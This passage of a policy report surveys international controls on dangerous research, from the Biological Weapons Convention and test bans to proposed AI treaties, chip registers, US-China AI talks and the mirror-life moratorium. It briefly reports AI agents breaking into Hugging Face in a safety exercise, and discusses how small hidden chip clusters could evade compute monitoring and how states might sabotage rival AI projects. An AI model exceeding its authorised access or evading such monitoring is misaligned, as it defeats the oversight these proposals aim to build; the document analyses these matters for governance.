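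American officials voiced suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. People who knew about the programme later revealed the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed victims' families and mapped where the dead had been. On a single day, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause.

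Residents of Sverdlovsk could not read about the plant in a newspaper or vote out the officials responsible for it. The convention did not protect them either, because it provided for no inspections. Patrick and Barton report that the US government believes Russia and North Korea still run secret programmes, though Russia denies this.

Even so, the convention had some effect. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* (Warmbrod et al., 2023) credits it with ending openly offensive programmes. No government now claims a right to have biological weapons, and the Soviet effort to hide its programme suggests that its leaders expected discovery to harm them. But the convention did not end the American programme, which had stopped before the convention existed.

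### The verification talks in 2026

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections. The elected government of the United States rejected the draft in 2001, which helped to keep biological research in autocracies uninspected. US officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories.

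Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda in 2022 by creating a working group, which decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an independent account of the August meeting in Geneva, says most delegations broadly support the draft report but Russia and Iran have raised objections. The United States questioned wording about legally binding measures. States also disagree about exports. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

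CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August. That figure overstates their progress, because any state can withdraw its provisional agreement until everyone has accepted the whole report. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

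A deal would still not send inspectors to any laboratory. The draft would create new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification. Members would consider the report at a conference in 2027, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

### The nuclear test bans

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world, including over countries that had no nuclear weapons. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing under an informal moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

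Talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests stalled because underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow foreign inspectors. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished negotiating in less than two weeks. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water with its own instruments, and could resume testing if the other did, so the treaty needed almost no outside enforcement.

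The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original members, and fallout declined within a few years. Nuclear weapons development continued. The United States conducted about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all underground. China and France did not join and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids underground explosions too. It enters into force only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when the treaty was drafted. This rule prevents any important state from staying outside while the others are bound, but it also lets any of the 44 block the treaty.

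President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for the United States, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted to ratify it, far short of the two-thirds majority required, and 51 voted against. Opponents argued that other states could hide small tests and that, without testing, the United States could not be sure its ageing warheads worked. Polls at the time showed that large majorities of Americans supported the treaty. Because 34 of 100 senators can block any treaty, an elected legislature can prevent international control even when most voters want it.

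The effect went beyond the United States. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, and is widely thought to be waiting for the United States to ratify first. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Its parliament approved the withdrawal with no votes against. By 2025 the treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states it needs to take effect, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

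Yet states have mostly followed the treaty's main rule even though the treaty is not in force. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed. This is partly because states planning to test had no reason to sign. The monitoring network, which already operates, also makes secret tests risky. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, but much smaller explosions are harder to detect. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied.

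Congress did more to restrain American nuclear testing than the Senate vote suggests. In 1992 it imposed a nine-month moratorium, which later presidents extended, but the Senate would not turn that restraint into a legal promise to other countries.

### Declarations on cloning, climate engineering and wild species

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty against cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain, China and South Korea wanted to allow. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. Britain and China voted against it and continued to permit research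 on cloned embryos. By insisting on the wider ban, its supporters lost a binding treaty against cloning babies.

In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a moratorium on climate engineering. Their decision invites governments not to allow climate engineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and the risks have been properly considered, with an exemption for small studies in controlled settings. The decision is not binding and the United States never ratified the convention, though campaigners often describe the decision as a global ban. Mexico's government cited it when announcing a ban on solar geoengineering, so a non-binding text can support a government that already wants to act. But the decision did not stop the start-up Make Sunsets from moving to Nevada.

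The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, has come closer to binding rules. In 2012 an American businessman spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off Canada, saying it would feed plankton and help salmon. The next year the protocol's members agreed an amendment that would prohibit fertilising the ocean except for research that a government has assessed and approved. Two-thirds of the members must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and only a handful have. No member has strong reasons to oppose it, but few see ratifying it as urgent.

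In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and indigenous organisations, considered a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Some members wanted to keep the option of using altered genes to wipe out invasive pests, while others feared irreversible changes to ecosystems. The proposal failed by a single vote, and members instead adopted a policy of judging each case separately. The moratorium would not have bound any state even if it had passed, though research funders might have hesitated to pay for work that conservationists had formally opposed.

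### The WHO's guidance and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) has so far relied on advice. Its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences recommends that governments, funders and laboratories assess how an experiment could go wrong or help someone cause harm, both before it starts and as it proceeds. The framework forbids nothing, and the WHO has no inspectors to check whether anyone follows it.

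The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would be binding. It would require members to reduce the risk of laboratory accidents and misuse, but it leaves the details to national law and does not ban gain-of-function research. States cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and sharing the vaccines and treatments that result. The WHO statement *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (Africa Global Village, May 2026) reports that members say they need more time, with a final deadline in May 2027. The annex could also send dangerous samples to more laboratories, so its effect on accidents would depend on how safe those laboratories are. The United States, which has the most high-containment laboratories, left the WHO in January 2026 and so is outside these talks.

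### Why some agreements changed conduct

Whether an agreement was legally binding does not explain whether states complied with it. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention while it was in force, but Russia, China and the United States have not openly broken the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force.

The Soviet record is the most useful comparison, because the same closed government kept one treaty and broke another. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, it moved its nuclear tests underground, though some leaked radioactivity. After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States would have noticed an atmospheric test within days and could have resumed its own, but it could not see inside Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the Soviet biological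 programme. The test ban also demanded less, since weapons designers could keep testing underground, while complying with the biological convention would have meant closing the whole programme.

This suggests that an autocracy will keep an agreement if others can detect a breach and respond, and if compliance does not mean giving up something it badly wants. Neither condition depends on elections. It also matters that states agree on exactly what to ban. The cloning talks failed because states disagreed about research embryos. The negotiators of 1963 avoided a similar failure by leaving out the tests on which they could not agree.

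States choose which treaties to join and tend to accept limits they would have respected anyway, so a good record of compliance may be weak evidence of a treaty's effect. This doubt applies less to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested heavily in the atmosphere until shortly before they signed it.

### Secrecy, small laboratories and slow talks

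Sceptics think the biological convention is the better guide to most dangerous research. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a laboratory that alters viruses can look like any other laboratory. Warmbrod et al. point out that diplomats designed the convention for natural germs, before gene synthesis became cheap, and that individuals can now do some biology at home. A dozen people working in a basement should be easier to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which concealed tens of thousands of employees.

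After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had sweeping powers to search Iraq, whose government denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had exposed a hidden programme by tracing supplies, without first finding the weapons. But Iraq accepted inspections only after losing a war, and a small team making one dangerous virus would need far less material.

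Inspections look more promising for large programmes than for small experiments. They can deter cheating without catching every case, because a government that hides a laboratory also risks exposure through defectors, intelligence agencies and purchase records. A state planning a few small experiments may still accept that risk.

The objection that talks are too slow is harder to answer. Members of the biological convention have spent most of the past three decades arguing about how to check compliance. In that time scientists invented CRISPR, and about six years later He Jiankui used it to edit embryos. The test ban of 1963 shows that a few governments can agree quickly on a narrow rule, though only after five years of failed talks on a broader one. National law can move faster. China's new crime took effect 27 months after the edited babies were announced, without any treaty, because the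 scandal gave its government a reason to act.

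## Proposed agreements on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how powerful AI systems may be. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements, and one draft sets the number of chips a company could own without registering them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development would continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues,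 2023) proposes certifying whole countries and restricting trade with those that are not certified. Other proposals call for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will restrain each other through threats of sabotage, without any treaty.

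| Proposal | Who has to join | What it restricts | How others check | What happens to a state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence services | No AI chips, then sanctions, with sabotage or air strikes as a last resort |
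| Conditional treaty | In practice, the states with leading developers | Training above a computing threshold, if auditors find the risk unacceptable | Audits by national AI safety institutes | The auditors have no power over it |
| Certification of countries | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Civilian AI above about 10^24 operations that does not meet international standards | An international organisation assesses each country's regulation | It loses trade in AI products with certified states |
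| Joint laboratory | The leading AI states | Training above 10^23 or 10^24 operations anywhere else | An international inspectorate | Depends on the treaty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody | Any project that rivals see as a bid for dominance | Espionage | Every state faces the same threat of sabotage |

Most of these proposals limit computing power, like the American pause proposed by Sanders and Casar, but the limits vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The American pause would begin at the top of that range.

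### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times that many, so the ban would rule out even models that are now old. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after a review of the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone can already download some models above the limit, so the draft would also ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations.

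Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster too small to require registration could do little forbidden training. States would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

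The draft restricts research itself far more than any older treaty on dangerous technology. Members would have to control or ban work on better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. No member could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could seek asylum in other member states.

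The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council in which each had a veto, at least until they admitted other members. This is a serious weakness. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other, but a government that discovered a breach this way might have to respond alone.

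Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement now, so they also outline a gradual start. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would limit training later, once both had tested ways to check the limits.

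### If voters refuse to join

Suppose most countries have joined the MIRI agreement, but the voters of a rich democracy reject it in a referendum. The country has one large data centre, as powerful as 20,000 H100s, and a local company wants to use it to train a model in the national language.

Members would normally refuse to sell the country AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would need permission to sell it other modern chips, including those in phones. The draft would also deny non-members the right to own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members might therefore act against the existing data centre before the company had trained anything. Local companies could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless members stopped that too.

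Suppose the members hold back and the company trains its model with 2 × 10^24 operations, which takes a little over a day. Satellites can detect a data centre of this size, and foreign intelligence services would probably be watching it. Under the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised run above the limit was an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could hack or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publicly state its target and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression.

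That agreement would not bind the country under attack, which never signed it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that training a language model counts as one. A country that voted to stay out would have given up its say in the rules, and other countries could still enforce them against it.

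A member country would find it hard to leave because it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A later referendum could end the country's membership but would not restore its AI industry.

### Audits and certificates

The conditional treaty would require developers above the threshold to pass audits of their models, their protection against theft and their risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Governments would give up much less than under the MIRI draft, because most development could continue.

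The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to reliably test whether an AI system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can change the results, and that no set of tests can cover every dangerous situation. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The effect of the conditional treaty therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince the public, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own AI treaty, would make developers show that a model is safe, though they concede that nobody can yet do this fully. That requirement might make the conditional treaty work much like a ban. If auditors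 had to prove danger instead, a model would go ahead despite any danger they failed to think of.

The institutes would also have to trust each other. A government may not let foreigners examine the inner workings of its best models, so each institute would probably carry out the most sensitive audits on its own country's developers. American and Chinese officials would then have to accept each other's results, even though both countries want to lead the field. In 2025 China had no single official institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work.

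An audit network has little influence over countries outside it. Trager and colleagues propose addressing this through trade. An International AI Organisation would set standards for civilian AI and certify countries that enforced them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, which would give exporters in those countries a reason to press their governments for better regulation. Aviation already works in a similar way. When American regulators find that a country's aviation authority falls below international standards, that country's airlines may not add new services to the United States.

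Of the proposals, this one seems best at giving outsiders a reason to join without threatening force. But it depends on the largest markets taking part, since China could probably support its own developers without access to Western customers. It also leaves out military AI, which rival governments may fear most.

### An international agency or laboratory

Many proposals would create an agency like the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, cameras and seals, mainly to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical, scarce and hard to make. But someone could copy a trained model in minutes, so an inspector who arrived after training finished might be too late.

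The nuclear system lets five states keep their weapons, and the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to the others. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse it.

Some proposals would assign the most dangerous research to a joint laboratory. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only an international laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to exceed 10^24 operations.

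The comparison with CERN is misleading. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone, whereas the leading AI companies can already pay for their own data centres and so have much less reason to join. Physicists elsewhere also remained free to build their own machines, but an AI laboratory would need a monopoly to end the race, and whoever controlled it would gain enormous power.

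### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can already stop each other from dominating the world through AI. If one state seemed close to doing so, another could corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or ultimately bomb them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They propose that states make these threats safer by telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response, and by building data centres away from cities.

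Nuclear deterrence relies on events that both sides can recognise, such as a missile launch. No such event marks a dangerous advance in AI, which might come from a new algorithm that outsiders never see. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one, and even attacking the right project might start a war.

Under the MIRI draft, states would also resort to sabotage and air strikes if everything else failed. The draft's advantage is that states would agree beforehand on a numerical limit and on milder steps to try first.

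### Finding the chips

Governments can enforce a limit on computing power only if they can find the chips. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could exceed the MIRI limit, and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find them. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Power used by the chips | Chance of finding the cluster |
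|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Very high |
| 10,000 | About a day | 7 megawatts | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Low |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Lower still |

Officials can find a large data centre by its heat and by its substations and transmission lines, which satellites can see. These methods do not work for 16 chips, which together draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. To find small clusters, officials would have to compare sales records with the register, question technicians and encourage people to report hidden chips.

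Inspectors would still need to know what the chips at a registered site were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. They could also repeat part of a declared computing job and compare the results. Chips that securely reported their own use would make monitoring easier, but Scher and colleagues think the technology needs another two to five years of work.

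Secret sites with about 1,000 chips are a particular worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these, 1 per cent of the lower estimate, could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. But they would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules long before it caught up with today's frontier models.

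Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

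This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. But a ban on research is much harder to check, because a few people can work on an algorithm with ordinary equipment. A single discovery could also suddenly weaken the limits on chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training about sevenfold.

The draft focuses less on how people use existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues doubted that any existing model could do enough AI research to matter much. Developers have since handed far more of their own research to AI agents, so an agreement signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how models are run as well as how they are trained. Monitoring both would be more intrusive and harder than monitoring training alone.

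### What legislatures would control

Elected bodies would have the most influence before an agreement took effect. An American president who submitted it as a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the nuclear test ban treaty failed to get in 1999. The president could make it an executive agreement instead, but Congress would probably still have to pass laws to bind private companies and fund inspections. The MIRI draft has no ratification clause, so each country's constitution would determine who had to approve it. Swiss citizens could probably force a referendum. In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress would decide.

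After ratification, the proposals would give legislatures very different amounts of power:

- Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments could amend the main text without asking other members' parliaments. The head of the technical body could also change the training limits for 30 days in an emergency.
- Under the conditional treaty, each parliament could question its own safety institute and set its budget, but could not easily overrule a pause that the network had ordered.
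- Certification would leave national legislatures to write the rules, under pressure to meet the international standard.
- A joint laboratory would probably answer to delegates from its member governments, as CERN does, and parliaments would control the money.
- Deterrence would leave legislatures with little to decide, because leaders and intelligence services would plan the sabotage in secret.

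Legislatures may not control withdrawal either. In 2019 President Trump took the United States out of a treaty on medium-range missiles without a vote in Congress.

### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

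InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the channel had no start date when it was announced, and that the two governments had not explained which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments might use the channel if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. California and New York have passed laws requiring this, but Congress has not, so the channel may depend on domestic legislation.

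Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The main result he announced afterwards was instead an agreement between the leaders to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

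That promise would extend a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent referred once to any military decision and once only to major operations. He described no way to check compliance and gave no start date for the incident channel. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

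The declaration and the channel resemble the opening steps of the MIRI draft, but neither limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The United Nations has made less progress on limits. President Trump has rejected international regulation of AI there. Business Standard reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, according to the Associated Press. The council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

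In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and reviews evidence without recommending policies. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against. The dialogue's first two meetings were set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI or can restrict research.

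China says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It has also proposed a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, as InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports. These positions are weak evidence that China would accept inspections, because neither has yet required it to limit its own developers.

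### Objections to a binding agreement

Some opponents object that a treaty would let foreigners decide what a country's own scientists may do. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for a training run in Texas. Supporters can reply that the United States let Soviet inspectors into missile sites under treaties of 1987 and 1991, and gained the same access in return. This reply is stronger for the two main powers than for other countries. A Brazilian company would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but Brazil would have no veto over either country's training runs.

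The risk of cheating is a stronger objection. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention but hid a huge weapons programme from the other members. Large AI projects are easier to find than biological ones because they need so many chips and so much power, but the reward for cheating could also be much greater if the first superintelligence decided what happened to everyone. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a secret project before it succeeded, and nobody knows how much warning they would have.

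According to AsiaOne, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead. Whether that is wise depends mainly on whether the United States could control a superintelligence it built first. MIRI's researchers doubt that it could. Supporters of an agreement also have a reason to negotiate early, since the United States will have less to offer if China catches up.

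Another worry is that the agreement itself would concentrate power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored buildings and keep track of researchers, and an autocracy could use these powers to control its own people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave as few as one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely fairly soon. If it is decades away, people would live under the extra surveillance for years in return for little protection.

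Others think a binding treaty is out of reach for now and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a compromise, a framework convention that starts with general duties and adds specific limits in later protocols. States may find this easier to sign, but the limits can take a long time to agree and bring into force. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and agreed on its first binding emission targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The protocol took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

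## Control by scientists, funders, suppliers and companies

Some controls on dangerous research cross borders without a treaty. Biologists in many countries share a profession and want to publish in the same journals. Laboratories order DNA from the same suppliers, and an AI company can stop its own training runs wherever its computers are. Scientists, journals, suppliers and companies can all refuse to take part in dangerous research without a parliament's permission. But voters did not choose them, and most can reverse their decisions at any time.

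### Recombinant DNA and bird flu

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from cancer-causing viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone breaking the moratorium. Scientists who broke it would have risked their reputations and probably their grants.

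The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the restrictions. In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principles into conditions for its grants, and Cambridge then extended those conditions to everyone doing this research in the city. Other countries wrote similar rules.

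Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was building Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to develop weapons. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting could influence Soviet academics without affecting the military's work.

The bird-flu pause of 2012 also extended to China, a closed autocracy. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Hualan Chen, who worked at a state institute in Harbin.

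The pause lasted just over a year. The scientists who called it had said they needed time to explain the benefits of the research, so they always meant to resume. In January 2013 they declared that the pause had served its purpose, though those who depended on American money had to wait for new funding rules. That May, Chen's team published a study of hybrids of bird flu and human flu, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs.

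Both pauses worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders knew each other. Both were also short, so neither shows that scientists would give up a line of research for good.

### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life asks for a permanent halt. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror cell would reverse both. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium.

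In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The 38 scientists work in nine countries, including China and Singapore (WHO, *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*). They demanded that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" unless compelling evidence shows it to be safe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and asked funders to say they would not pay for it.

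Several of the 38 had once wanted to build mirror organisms themselves, and governments had paid for early steps. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to design and build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work.

Institutions have since responded in several ways:

- In February 2025, participants at a meeting held 50 years after Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk.
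- Later that year several American funders ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.
- In July the American government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.
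- In September scientists and officials met in Singapore to discuss rules.

None of these steps is a global ban, and many of the funding rules do not cover private money. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium.

Scientists agree much less about the steps that lead towards a mirror cell. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them can last longer. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins, would help manufacture such drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Others worry about losing valuable medicines.

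Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in Hangzhou and is not one of the 38, told Chemistry World that he supported caution but did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). The 38 thought one was at least ten years away.

Chinese scientists have also helped to lead the campaign. Chenli Liu, who signed the 2024 warning, heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is one of four co-chairs of an expert group drafting policies to prevent mirror life, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Scientists can therefore spread a norm to a country whose citizens cannot vote for it, at least while the government has no reason to object.

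Mirror life is an unusually easy test of such a norm because researchers give up much less by following it than virologists or AI developers would. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and it would have few obvious uses, since chemists can make mirror molecules without one. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons already existed when experts warned about them, and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

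Even so, somebody might try to create a mirror organism. According to RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), the usual approach of watching a technology and managing harms as they appear would fail, because nobody could contain a mirror organism once it spread. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises the same research, says some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own precautions or want a weapon. RAND's researchers want the United States to work with China from the start, since an effort limited to allies could provoke a race to build the first mirror organism.

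### Journals and funders

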